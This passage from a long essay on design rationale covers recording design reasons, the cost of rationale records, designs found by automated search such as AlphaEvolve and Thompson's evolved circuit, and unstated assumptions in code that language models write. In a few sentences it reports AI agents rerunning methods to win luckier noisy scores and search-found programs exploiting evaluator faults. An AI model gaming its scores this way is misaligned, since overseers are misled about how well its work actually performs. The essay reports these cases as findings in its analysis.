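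Parnas and Clements seem to recognise this. Their policy of recording rejected alternatives is the one important way their documents differ from the ideal ones. Their polished documents therefore preserve the part of the real history that they expect maintainers to ask about, and they are not proposing to invent a false one.

It isn't obvious how this exception fits with rewriting the documents after a change. Suppose the firm made steel brackets for two years before the customer lowered the mass limit to 1.5 kg. The revised documents would present aluminium as the original choice and could list steel as an alternative rejected as too heavy. Every reason in them would be correct for the current product, but a technician who found a steel bracket on an older machine might think somebody had fitted the wrong part. Architecture decision records avoid this problem by keeping the old decision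 and marking it as superseded.

Parnas and Clements cite their requirements document for the A-7E aircraft's software as evidence that careful documentation is worthwhile. Years after the software entered service, testers still relied on the document to choose their tests, and people planning changes used it to describe what could and couldn't change. This is good evidence that an accurate, well-organised document is useful, but it doesn't show that readers were better off without the history, since nobody gave them a version that included it.

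### Where a reconstruction is good enough

Gruber and Russell (1992), in *Generative Design Rationale*, make a stronger case for reconstruction. They argue that tools that record designers' notes and replay them later may be inadequate. They propose software that constructs explanations on request, from background knowledge and information it collected during the design. *A Framework for Constructive Design Rationale* (2011) also treats rationale as something people construct, not as a fixed record.

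A constructed explanation is attractive because it can answer questions that nobody foresaw. If a customer asks why the bracket isn't made of magnesium, the meeting notes won't help if magnesium never came up, but an engineer with the load, the mass limit and a table of materials can work out an answer. Gruber and Russell's method still uses information from the design process, so it doesn't dispense with history altogether.

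For someone deciding whether to keep a design, a reconstruction is often enough and can be better than the history. A safety reviewer can judge whether the hollow spacer will hold from a calculation of the load at which it would buckle, and knowing that it was chosen because it was in stock doesn't help her. The calculation is also more useful to a new employee who wants to understand how the part works.

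Replacing the part is less straightforward. Suppose a supplier offers the 55-gram solid spacer at half the price of the hollow one. If the file has only the reconstructed reason, "hollow spacer, because it is the lightest", the buyer may turn the offer down, assuming that somebody needed the low weight. She would learn from the historical reason that nobody chose the hollow spacer for its weight. She would still have to check the total mass, because other engineers may since have used up the 15 grams it saved.

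The history matters more to an engineer who wants to try a rejected alternative. Suppose the first engineer tested a plastic spacer and it cracked in the cold. A second engineer who reconstructs the reasons from the drawings and requirements may find nothing against plastic, especially if the requirements don't mention temperature. She might repeat the failed test, or put a plastic spacer into production without testing it. The finished bracket contains no trace of the plastic spacer, so she could learn of the earlier attempt only from a note, an old purchase order or somebody who remembers it.

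People who want to learn from a design's mistakes also need to know what its designers believed at the time. Fischer and colleagues point out that designs often depend on wrong predictions about how the product will perform. If designers write down their predictions, others can compare them with actual use and improve how they predict. Someone who reconstructs the rationale already knowing that the product failed can easily substitute what the designers should have expected for what they did expect. Investigators have the same difficulty when they must decide whether a firm knew about a danger before it sold the product.

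Accidental reasons can matter to a manager too. If engineers keep taking parts from the stockroom because an order takes two weeks, the firm may want to speed up its ordering. A manager would not learn about the delay from polished documents that give only a good argument for each choice.

Recording both kinds of reason need not take much space. The engineer could write "hollow spacer, because it was in stock, 3 March", and his colleague could add "lightest of the three that fit, weighed 7 April". McCall similarly recommends that each entry of feedback on a design name its author and indicate whether it came from discussion, from building the product or from using it, so that later readers can give experience more weight than speculation and know whom to ask.

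## What rationale records cost and how they are used

Writing "hollow spacer, because it was in stock" takes the engineer less than a minute. Whether the note is worth that time depends on how often somebody later wants to know the reason, finds the note, and makes a better decision because of it.

### How often people ask why

Herbsleb and Kuwana (1993) collected the questions that software designers asked one another, using the minutes of 38 meetings and videotapes of three. They coded what each question was about and counted 940 such targets. The designers asked "why" about roughly 6 percent of them. On this evidence, recording reasons looks like a poor use of a designer's time.

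A 2010 survey of professional developers gives the opposite impression. The researchers asked developers which hard-to-answer questions they had recently had about code. They received 371 questions from 179 people and grouped them into 94 distinct questions in 21 categories. The largest categories, on intent and rationale, covered what the code does, what it is supposed to do, and why somebody wrote it this way. Only the last of these is about design rationale, so the survey somewhat overstates the demand for it.

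Both results can be true. People in a design meeting make the decisions themselves and have often heard the arguments already, while a developer who opens a file years later probably wasn't at the meeting.

The two studies also counted different questions, since Herbsleb and Kuwana included every question people asked and the survey covered only those that were hard to answer. Suppose a team asks 100 questions, six of them about reasons. If three of those six and two of the other 94 are hard to answer, then questions about reasons make up 6 percent of all the questions but 60 percent of the hard ones.

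Counting questions also misses people who guess instead of asking, so Kuffner looked at conjectures as well as questions when he analysed recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on a design. He hypothesised that complete design information would answer every question and make unsupported guesses unnecessary. The number of questions also depended on how he ran the sessions. After a change in procedure, two later subjects drew on the examiner's knowledge far more often than an earlier one had, so a low count may mean that people had nobody to ask.

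### What developers want to know about a change

Programmers save their code changes in sets called commits, usually with a short message. In *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits* (2019), Al Safwan and Servant interviewed 20 developers about what they look for when they want to know why somebody made a commit, and surveyed another 24. Most said they looked for such reasons at least several times a week, and that finding them took over 20 minutes in hard cases.

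The interviewees divided the rationale of a commit into 15 components. Three concern its purpose: what the programmer wanted to achieve, why that was needed and what benefit it would bring. Three concern the choice: the constraints, the alternatives and the "selected alternative". The other nine describe the change itself: what the programmer modified, an explanation of those modifications, their location, how they achieve the goal, their dependencies, their side effects, their maturity stage, who made them and when. Some of these nine, such as who made the change and when, are not part of a design rationale as defined here. The "selected alternative" is part of one, and the researchers express it as the question of why the programmer made those specific changes and not others, which is a contrastive question.

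Five of the components stand out because developers have trouble finding them or seldom write them down.

| Component | How often developers need it, on average | Among the hardest to find? | Among the least recorded? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternatives | Several times a year | Yes | Yes |
| Selected alternative | Several times a month | No | Yes |
| Constraints | Several times a month | No | Yes |
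| Maturity stage | Several times a month | No | Yes |
| Side effects | Several times a month | Yes | No |

Developers rarely need a list of the alternatives, but they often need to know why the programmer chose one over the others, which is hard to explain without knowing at least one rejected alternative. The low figure for alternatives may therefore understate how useful it would be to record them.

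The figures are the developers' own estimates. The interviewees' figures for each component come only from those who considered it part of rationale, so someone who never thinks about alternatives would not have lowered the average for alternatives. The researchers had also shown every interviewee a preliminary list of nine components, which included alternatives and the selected alternative. They did so only after the interviewees had made their own lists, which limits the influence but doesn't remove it.

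### What readers find

Researchers who studied the documentation of heating and ventilation systems found that readers looked for rationale and often found it missing. A typical design has about 150 parameters that influence one another, and their values depend on building codes, physical laws, the client's requirements and the work of other trades. An engineer who wants to make a duct smaller, for example, can read its present size in the document, but she also needs to know whether that size comes from the building code, the airflow or the space available above the ceiling.

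A design rationale document can still leave many questions unanswered. Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, tested this with designers reusing an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem. Horner and Atwood report that questions about rationale were by far the most frequent in the design evaluation meetings, and that the documents answered only 41 percent of them.

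*Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (Sutcliffe and Ryan, 1997) reports the same 41 percent as a share of all the designers' questions. According to the paper, the documents answered questions about the reasons for decisions and the possible choices. The other 59 percent included questions about how the product worked and what properties its interfaces had.

If Sutcliffe and Ryan are right, many of the unanswered questions were about things a rationale document isn't meant to contain, and an ordinary technical description might have answered them. But if Horner and Atwood are right, the documents failed at their main purpose, answering rationale questions, more often than they succeeded. Janet Burge's later survey of the field also gives the figure as a share of rationale questions. The causes Horner and Atwood report fit that reading too, since one is that the analysts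 had failed to record some of the questions, options or criteria.

### Twelve designers and a gas jet

Sutcliffe and Ryan tested whether working designers could use QOC, the notation of questions, options and criteria. They spent about 20 minutes teaching it to around 12 software designers from one company, then gave them 15 minutes to sketch the choices involved in a safety device for a gas jet, which must not cause an explosion. A manager had judged the problem realistic for them.

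The designers spent 31 percent of their talk on the notation, more than on any other topic, and 24 percent on alternative designs. They often argued over whether an idea was an option or a criterion. "Handling power failure", for instance, could be either, because it is a standard for judging a design and also a feature one can add. The designers still weighed the main options against each other, though not in much depth.

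Much of the difficulty was probably due to inexperience, as Sutcliffe and Ryan acknowledge. But when they asked seven of the designers eight months later, none had used QOC since. Five said they hadn't had the opportunity, and two said it was unsuitable. Their managers had not asked them to use it. None expected to use it again, and one reason they gave was that it took too much time for the benefit.

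Six of the designers rated QOC straight after the session on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they gave it 5 for ease of learning but only 3 for usefulness in their field. All but one of the designers used some other design notation, so they weren't opposed to methods in general.

The designers mostly added features to existing software or produced new versions of it. They said this seldom involved new designs, because they reused the old ones. Yet people who change existing code have the greatest need to know why it is the way it is. These designers might have had more use for a record somebody else had written. Sutcliffe and Ryan suggest introducing the method with a library of finished rationales.

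### Five barriers

Horner and Atwood ask why far more papers describe systems for recording rationale than report successes with them. They follow a reason from the designer who has it to the later designer who needs it, identify four places where it can get lost, and add the organisation as a fifth barrier.

The cognitive barrier is the limit on how many options designers can examine, which makes their rationale incomplete from the start. More people can think of more options, but somebody has to keep everyone informed and combine their views. In a separate book chapter, *Effective Design Rationale*, Horner and Atwood add the danger of groupthink, where a close-knit team under a tight deadline quickly adopts a poor solution and spends its remaining effort on minor issues. They think that structuring the discussion around the important issues could help, but that a tool alone won't fix a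 team's bad habits.

Capture means recording the reason for a decision. Designers who do this at the time have to interrupt their work, but if they wait, they may forget the reason. They also make many decisions in casual conversations where nobody is taking notes. Horner and Atwood mention people who disagree with a proposal but keep quiet to avoid a confrontation. If this happened in a meeting, the minutes would suggest that everyone agreed.

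Designers also leave things out on purpose. A written reason can help a competitor or embarrass its author, and someone who bypassed an official procedure may not want to document it. If the engineer rejected titanium because of a quarrel with the supplier, he has a motive to write "too expensive", and a better template won't remove that motive. Horner and Atwood recommend privacy and security features, but hiding a reason from outsiders may also hide it from the engineer who later needs it.

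Retrieval fails when the reason exists but the reader can't find it. The author has to guess what will be relevant, and the reader may know only that something is missing, which makes searching difficult. Structured records are easier to search than free text but take more work to write. If searching is too difficult, readers will stop using the records, and designers will then have little reason to add to them.

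A reader who finds the right entry must still decide whether the old reason applies to her problem, which takes knowledge of both projects. This difficulty is called the usage barrier. The original designer hardly ever learns whether the entry helped anyone. The software can confirm that it has stored the text, but he can't tell from that whether it was the right text to store.

The organisational barrier is that the people who build a rationale system can't make anyone use it, because they don't control employees' rewards and can't order managers to require it. Horner and Atwood therefore recommend adding rationale features to a program that people already use, and giving some benefit to the person who enters the rationale. The seven designers who dropped QOC had no support from management, no QOC software, and no use for QOC in their daily work.

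Horner and Atwood list these barriers without measuring how much each one matters, so a team can use the list to help explain a failure but not to choose which barrier to work on. The list does show why one remedy may not be enough. Recording every meeting, for example, would make capture easier but leave much more material to search.

### Who does the work and who benefits

The person who writes a rationale record is often not the one who benefits from it. Horner and Atwood take this point from Jonathan Grudin, who studied software for groups and warned against giving the work to one set of people and the benefit to another. According to an MIT project page, designers tend to find recording rationale uninteresting and more trouble than it is worth, because designing is the exciting part and the documentation mostly helps somebody else.

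We can see the mismatch in a simple calculation. Suppose a note takes *c* minutes to write, and *n* people later read the file. Each of them has a probability *p* of needing the note, saves *s* minutes if she does, and spends *r* minutes reading it. The note saves time overall if

*n*(*ps* − *r*) > *c*.

Suppose a note takes two minutes to write and six seconds to read, and saves each reader who needs it a 20-minute search. If one reader in 20 needs it, the note saves 54 seconds per reader on average, so three readers save more time than it took to write. If only one in 250 needs it, reading the note takes slightly more time on average than it saves, so it never makes up the writing time, however many people read the file.

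If the author never reads the file again, he loses two minutes whatever the values of *n* and *p*. He may therefore skip a note that would save his colleagues an hour, even if he isn't lazy and understands its value. He has a better motive to write it if he will still be on the project a year later and will have forgotten the reason, because he will then be one of the readers.

Horner and Atwood point out that a rationale record that takes less time to write may be incomplete or inaccurate, and that a reader who draws a wrong conclusion from it can be worse off than with no record. Their conference paper says that a major shortcoming of rationale systems is the failure to reduce the burden on the original designers, but the otherwise similar passage in their book chapter refers to the burden on reviewers instead. Both complaints are reasonable, because a system that is easier for one group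 is often harder for the other.

They propose that communicating with some future designer should no longer be the main goal. They argue that the purpose of design rationale research is to improve designs, so tools should mainly help designers think about their present problem, sometimes without keeping a permanent record. This removes the mismatch, since the people who do the work also benefit from it. But this approach no longer aims to help maintainers, and the developers in Al Safwan and Servant's study were looking for reasons several times a week.

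### Whether records improve decisions

The best way to settle this would be to compare what people achieve with and without a record, but few researchers have done so. Burge (2008), in *Design Rationale: Researching under Uncertainty*, found that after more than 30 years of research, many and perhaps most rationale projects had received little or no empirical evaluation, and few studies had examined what practitioners needed. She concluded that researchers still didn't know whether rationale was worth the cost of collecting it, though she was hopeful about the field's future.

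One exception is an experiment by Falessi, Becker and Cantone, in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (2006). They examined what happens when requirements change and people have to reconsider a design, as when a customer changes the mass limit for a bracket. Burge lists the participants as 50 graduate students. Falessi, Ali Babar and colleagues later wrote in *Applying Empirical Software Engineering to Software Architecture* (2010) that both individuals and teams in the experiment made more effective decisions when they had the rationale documents.

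This is direct evidence that a written rationale helps with the kind of task for which people usually recommend keeping one. It doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the work, because participants received a finished document and didn't have to write it, keep it up to date or find it among hundreds of others. The result therefore helps estimate the saving *s* in the calculation above, but not the writing time *c* or the chance *p* that a reader will need the document.

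The choice of participants matters too. Falessi and colleagues observe that software architects are usually senior people, and that their own students don't usually get jobs as architects straight after graduating. An experienced architect might work out more of the missing reasons unaided, which would make the documents less valuable, but she might also make better use of them.

Falessi, Briand and colleagues later studied how much of the documentation people need, since complete documentation is usually too expensive to write, maintain and read. *The value of design rationale information* (2013) reports two experiments, with 75 master's students in total, on which categories of information, such as assumptions or related requirements, people needed for different activities. An item's value depended on its category, and each category's value depended on the activity. Keeping only the items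 that people had needed at least half the time left, on average, about half of the full documentation.

A team could use this finding to drop the fields it seldom needs for its own work. It would have to know in advance what that work will be, though, because a record tailored to one activity may omit information needed for another. Halving the number of items also may not halve the time it takes to write them.

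The 50 percent threshold is often too strict, given how long a note takes to write. For a single reader, ignoring the time spent reading the note, the threshold is correct when writing the note takes half as long as the search it replaces. A two-minute note that replaces a 20-minute search is worth writing if the chance that the reader needs it is above one in ten. With more readers, the required chance is lower.

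A team that keeps only frequently needed items is most likely to delete rejected alternatives, because people rarely need them. Most people who open the bracket's file will never think of using a plastic spacer, so the team would delete the note that one had cracked in the cold. That note could save the one engineer who does think of plastic far more than 20 minutes.

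## Designs found by automated search

A search-found design is one picked by an algorithm that generates candidates and scores them. The algorithm can automatically store every candidate it tries, so a reason for rejecting one, such as the plastic spacer's failure in the cold, need not depend on somebody's memory. But it usually stores only a score for each rejected candidate, without identifying the feature that made the score bad.

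### How a search works and what it keeps

Suppose the firm now wants the aluminium bracket to be as light as possible, and has a program search for the best shape. A candidate is a plate of a certain thickness with some holes in it to save metal. The program repeats three steps:

1. Generate new candidates, at random or by altering earlier ones.
2. Score each candidate. Here, a simulation calculates its mass and checks whether it can carry the load.
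3. Select the best candidates as the starting point for the next round.

It stops when the scores no longer improve or the time runs out.

In several recent systems, including Google's AlphaEvolve, the candidates are computer programs generated by a language model. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a user gives AlphaEvolve instructions, an example program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new program. The system puts earlier programs into prompts, the language model proposes changes, and the evaluator scores the results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that themselves searched for mathematical objects. A question about why such an object has one form rather than another may therefore concern AlphaEvolve's search for the program or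 the program's search for the object.

AlphaEvolve's database is meant to supply good programs for the next round, not to preserve a history. Only correct programs with high scores enter it, and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that the database deletes some of them once it is full. Rejected candidates may disappear unless somebody also keeps a log.

A full log is possible, though. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, recording each program's source code, its score, the prompt that led to it and the earlier program it came from. The collection contains 10,672 different programs, or about 88 per run. Searches over simpler objects can test far more candidates. The search in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) scored 50 circuits in each of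 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests.

An entry in the bracket's log might read "candidate 2,310: 980 grams, breaks under load". A reader learns which requirement the candidate failed, but not whether the plate was too thin or one of the holes was too close to the edge.

Some systems store more than scores. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) mentions Evolution of Heuristics, which develops a verbal description of each idea together with the code, and ReEvo, which adds written reflections on the results.

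### The argument that something is lost

An engineer who inherits a design found by automated search may find it harder to change than one a person made. To change a design safely, the engineer has to know what each of its features depends on. The search doesn't record those dependencies, and the finished design doesn't show them.

Human designers often fail to record their reasons too, but a colleague can ask them. An engineer may remember that he put a hole 20 mm from the edge because an earlier plate tore when the hole was closer. The hole's position may matter just as much when a program chose it, but then there is no designer to ask.

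An engineer who can't ask why a design is the way it is may be able to guess if it resembles others she knows, but some designs found by automated search don't. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Kaushik Sengupta, who led a project that used deep learning to design radio chips, says of the chips that "humans cannot really understand them". His remark is about how the chips look to an expert, and leaves open how much an expert could learn by experimenting on one.

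### Searching again instead of changing the design

Engineers don't always need to know what each feature depends on, because they may be able to test a changed design thoroughly or replace it with a new one. Engineers on NASA's Space Technology 5 mission did both. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design a communications antenna for the mission's three satellites, each about 53 cm across. Their first antenna had four arms of bent wire. The search designed one arm, and the program copied it three times.

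While that antenna was being flight-tested, the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work for signals from almost straight overhead, where four symmetrical arms leave a blind spot. The team therefore restricted the new search to antennas with a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which they had found difficult to make precisely enough. Because the satellite spins about 40 times a minute, they changed the score to favour a signal that was equally strong all the way round.

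The team changed the software and found a new antenna in less than a month, without having to work out why the first antenna's wires bent where they did or which bends they could keep. The new antenna met the requirements in a test chamber and went into space in March 2006.

The team's account answers some contrastive questions well. The antenna has one arm rather than four because of the blind spot, and its wire doesn't branch because branches were hard to make. If a later mission went back to the original orbit, an engineer who knew the first reason could consider four arms again. But the account doesn't explain why the wire bends at one point rather than a centimetre further along. The engineers chose the limits of the search and how it scored candidates, so those are the choices whose reasons people can still write down.

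Each satellite carried two antennas, which let the team compare the evolved design with a contractor's conventional one. In measurements on a model of the satellite, two conventional antennas reached 38 percent efficiency, one of each reached 80 percent, and two evolved ones reached 93 percent. These results are a good answer to "why the evolved antenna rather than the conventional one?" They can't explain any single bend in the evolved antenna, because the team replaced the whole antenna at once.

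Searching again was a good solution here because the team had a reliable simulator, could test the result on the ground, and could replace the entire part. A new search won't help someone who wants to drill one more hole in a bracket that is already in 10,000 machines. They could still test a drilled bracket, but only under the conditions they think of.

### What a full log can answer

A complete search log, unlike most human project files, lets a reader tell which options were rejected and which never came up. If no candidate in the log was made of titanium, the search never tried titanium. The log also records the order in which candidates appeared and which earlier candidates each one came from, information that McCall wanted human records to keep.

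But a large number of candidates doesn't guarantee much variety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce specific faults in language models, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel and could see what the others had tried. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate program.

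Across all the runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods for ten faults, but many of the methods were similar. For sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The log therefore contains few serious alternatives to preference optimisation for power seeking, and the winning method used it in large part because the agents followed the dominant literature.

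In this search, an agent also had to explain its method before training a model, in a short paper covering the motivation, the training objective and the data. The system froze the text before anyone saw a result, and a second AI model rejected it if it didn't match the code. A reader can therefore look up the argument for each of the 1,601 methods. But the papers were finished before the experiments, so they can't explain why a method did badly, and the only record against a rejected method is its score.

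A log of programs can reveal some dependences without further experiments. If a new program differs from its parent in one respect and scores worse, that difference is probably the cause. This inference uses the method of difference, which Lipton borrows from Mill. But one step often changes several things. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits in their logs into nine types, such as adjusting a number or restructuring the program, and 67 percent belonged to at least two types.

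They also found that about 30 percent of the lines of code added in a typical run were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Returning lines aren't always wasteful, since code that harmed one version of a program may help another. But the share of returning lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

### Finding dependences by experiment

It may be hard to tell from a design found by automated search what it depends on, but people can experiment on it to find out. Thompson's circuit is a difficult test of this approach because it breaks most of the rules engineers use to keep circuits understandable.

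Thompson's circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The search configured 100 cells in the corner of a reprogrammable chip. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, while a complete wave of the slower tone lasts about a thousandth of a second. The circuit had no clock, so it had to time the waves using only these cells. The score was roughly the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, and nothing else about the circuit counted.

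The final circuit appeared to work perfectly. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson first traced the connections and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He then had a program choose a cell at random, hold its output constant and test the circuit again. If the circuit did worse, the program released the cell. Otherwise it kept the cell's output constant and moved on to another. This left 32 cells whose outputs couldn't be held constant without making the circuit perform worse.

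Some of the 32 cells in Thompson's circuit had no wired connection through which they could affect its output. Yet holding one such cell's output constant made the circuit perform much worse, even though no other cell used that output. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. An engineer who relied on the wiring diagram would have removed these cells as useless.

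The procedure could also miss cells with small effects. The program detected no harm when it held any one of several cells in one corner constant, but holding them all constant had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to check these cells himself, watching the output for several minutes at a time. Anyone who removes the parts of a design one by one can overlook parts in the same way.

Further tests showed that the circuit depended on temperature and on its position on the chip, which the score did not take into account. The circuit worked at about 31 °C, the temperature during the search, but its output became unsteady for one of the tones at 43 °C and for the other at 23.5 °C. When Thompson moved it to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit from the final population, which had not been the best in the original position, came within 0.1 percent of a perfect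 score in the new one. Thompson could try this rejected alternative because he still had the whole population.

Engineers who later returned to the circuit found that the unconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical. They also studied the first circuit in the search that had responded to the tones, where the mechanism was easier to observe. They never explained how the circuit measured the length of a wave, and it didn't work when they rebuilt it from separate chips. But they established that the circuit returned to the same stable state during every wave, so it was very unlikely to fail suddenly after long use. An engineer deciding whether to use the circuit would care more about that than about a complete explanation.

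Experiments can also show that a feature does nothing useful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. An early program in the search made a small addition to a known type of probe, while the last one had complicated extra components. On the test data, the evolved programs improved on the initial one by less than the researchers had expected. Some of the extra components may therefore have helped only on the data used in the search. Removing them one at a time would test this.

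Chen and colleagues' agents also produced more complex methods as a run went on. The later methods scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. So a component's presence in a winning method is poor evidence that the component helps.

They also removed parts of the search itself. They scored each method by the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. On sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent when the agents couldn't read one another's results, and from 29.4 to 20.7 percent without the initial survey of the literature. They tried each condition only once, so the differences may be partly due to chance. These comparisons also test which parts of the search help it find a good method, not why the winning method works.

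### When the search never tried the foil

Unlike an exact optimiser, most searches don't guarantee the best allowed design. The winner scored better than the other candidates the search tried, but the search didn't score the rest of the design space, so forcing a foil can produce a design that scores better than the winner.

Suppose the search returns a 1,040-gram bracket with three holes, and a colleague asks, "Why three holes rather than two?" The right answer depends on what happened to two-hole brackets in the search.

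| What the log or a new search shows | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| The log contains no bracket with two holes | The program never tried two holes |
| The lightest two-hole bracket in the log weighs 1,090 grams | The two-hole brackets that the program tried were at least 50 grams heavier |
| A new search restricted to two holes finds one that weighs 1,010 grams | The first search missed a better design |

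In the last case, having three holes has no advantage that could explain the choice, so the explanation lies in the path the search took. Perhaps an early bracket with three holes did well, and the program spent the rest of its time on variations of it. An exact optimiser picks a design because it is the best, so the cause of the choice also justifies it. In an ordinary search the cause may not justify the choice, as when the engineer used the hollow spacer because it was in stock.

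The 50-gram difference in the middle row may also be misleading, because the search compared whole designs and the colleague asked about only one feature. If every two-hole bracket in the log happened to have a thicker plate, the thickness could account for all of the extra mass.

Pelleriti and colleagues found something similar in real searches. They took 36 programs from the middle of various runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 tests for each. This improved 22 of the programs. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the final best program of the same run, 13 matched or beat it. On a problem about spacing points in a triangle, the run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, and a program from the middle of it reached 0.886 after tuning. The search had ranked that program below the final one because of its settings, not its structure. The final programs might have improved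 with tuning too, so the experiment doesn't show which structures were best.

Sometimes a better foil appears only when someone runs a different search. AlphaEvolve's best reported result for packing 32 circles into a square was 2.93794, where higher is better. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents a similar open-source system, reports 2.93956. Quality therefore can't explain why AlphaEvolve chose its circle packing over the later one. CodeEvolve's advantage wasn't general, since AlphaEvolve's result for packing 11 hexagons remained slightly better.

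Chance also affects which design a search finds. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had each set a new best score in their run, and gave a language model each program's original prompt ten more times. The model nearly always wrote a working program but almost never reproduced the original, and the new programs typically reached 76 percent of the original score. The prompt therefore explains much of the success, but not why the search found that particular program.

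If the scores are noisy, even the ranking of the candidates is partly luck. Chen and colleagues point out that each of their winners had the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes the winning score too high on average. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores were normally distributed, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, and only chance would explain why that method beat the runner-up. Some of the agents tried to exploit this noise. In 26 of the 39 attempts the researchers classified as cheating, they reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

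For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, so the winning scores were not just luck. This supports choosing the winning method over no training, but not over the second-place method.

A design can also win because of a fault in the scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes finds programs that raise the score without solving the problem, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandles. A program can also get better at the tests used in the search while getting worse at others. Pelleriti and colleagues checked some results from programming contests against private tests. On one problem, one system's changes gained 1,606 rating points, while another's lost 1,610 despite improving its score on the public tests. The log would correctly record the public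 score as the reason for choosing the later program, even though the earlier one was better.

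## Choices that language models make without saying so

An automated search compares many candidates and can at least keep their scores. A language model writing a program from a short request may produce only one, leaving the programmer with working code but no record of what else would have met the request.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) gives the example of a request for a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius. The request doesn't mention negative radii. A program that applies the usual formula, 4π*r*³/3, to any number returns −33.51 for a radius of −2. Another program might stop with an error. The two agree on every positive radius and both satisfy the request, so the model makes a design decision by writing either one. The programmer may notice the decision if the code contains a line that rejects negative numbers, but not if it contains only the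 formula.

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, calls such a choice an implicit assumption. The request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but lead to meaningfully different code. Even very short programs can contain several. When asked for two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code that settled several questions the request left open. The code returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, stops at the first pair, and returns an empty list if there is no pair. In 180 deliberately ambiguous tasks, Wu counts an average of 3.8 implicit assumptions per program, some of them about speed or memory use.

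In its example of two-digit years, the textbook chapter *Rationale* describes programmers who lost track of a reason they once had. When a language model makes the choice, it may be that no person ever had a reason for it. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that once the code exists, it is difficult to tell which assumptions came from the developer. A maintainer who finds the empty list may therefore keep it for years, believing that somebody wanted it.

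### What tests and reviews miss

Programmers usually check code by running tests, which are example inputs with expected results. To find out whether tests expose open points, Mitsui built 40 small tasks, each with one known open point and two reference programs meant to differ only on that point. Three models each wrote five sets of tests per task, 600 in all. In 42.7 percent of the sets (31.0 to 49.5 percent across the models), no test passed on one reference program and failed on the other. For example, if a set for the sphere function tries only radii of 1, 3.5 and 10, both versions pass, and the programmer doesn't learn how the code handles negative radii.

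The remaining sets do separate the two programs, but a test that separates them also requires one of the two results. The model that wrote the test has therefore made the choice again, without anyone asking the programmer.

Reviews of the finished work did worse. Mitsui showed a model the requirement, the tests and the code for ten tasks and asked where the code might differ from what the user intended. Only 4 of 30 reviews named the ambiguity Mitsui had planted. When the model reviewed the requirement instead, all 30 reviews named it, but they typically listed seven points each, and only 17.3 percent of the points concerned the planted ambiguity. Some of the others may have been real ambiguities too, but a programmer would still have to read them all without knowing which ones affect the result.

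Other studies suggest that models report ambiguity too readily. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, asked several older models whether requirements were ambiguous, and only about half of the requirements the models flagged were. On an even mix of clear and ambiguous requirements, a model could get that score by flagging every one. The system in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) looks for ambiguous phrases before any code exists and offers the user two readings of each. It allows at most three reports per run, and in one test 60 runs produced 172 of the 180 possible reports. Because most runs reached the limit, users can learn little from the number of reports about how ambiguous a text is.

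### Asking the same model again

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs. Several tools use these differences to find what the request leaves open. ClarifyGPT, as Mitsui describes it, samples several programs for one request and runs them on the same inputs. If the results differ, it asks the user about the difference. TiCoder looks for tests that split the sampled programs as evenly as possible, asks the user to accept or reject each test, and eliminates the programs that don't match the answer.

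Both tools depend on the samples disagreeing. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether samples disagree. They gave three models standard programming problems that Papadakis and other colleagues had earlier made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. In one problem set, a collection of short Python tasks called MBPP, all ten samples behaved identically on the test inputs for 50 to 73 percent of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. With 25 samples, the range was 24 to 62 percent.

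Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse. It does no harm when the model's reading matches what the user wanted, but often the two differ. One of the original MBPP tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions consistently returned the largest number of either kind, while the hidden tests required the largest whole number. On 23 to 55 percent of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten samples agreed on a reading that failed the hidden tests. Without those tests, a user can't tell whether the samples agree on the right reading or a wrong one.

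*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) suggests that one cause is training, which penalises hedging and pushes models towards a single confident interpretation. Richter and Papadakis leave the cause open.

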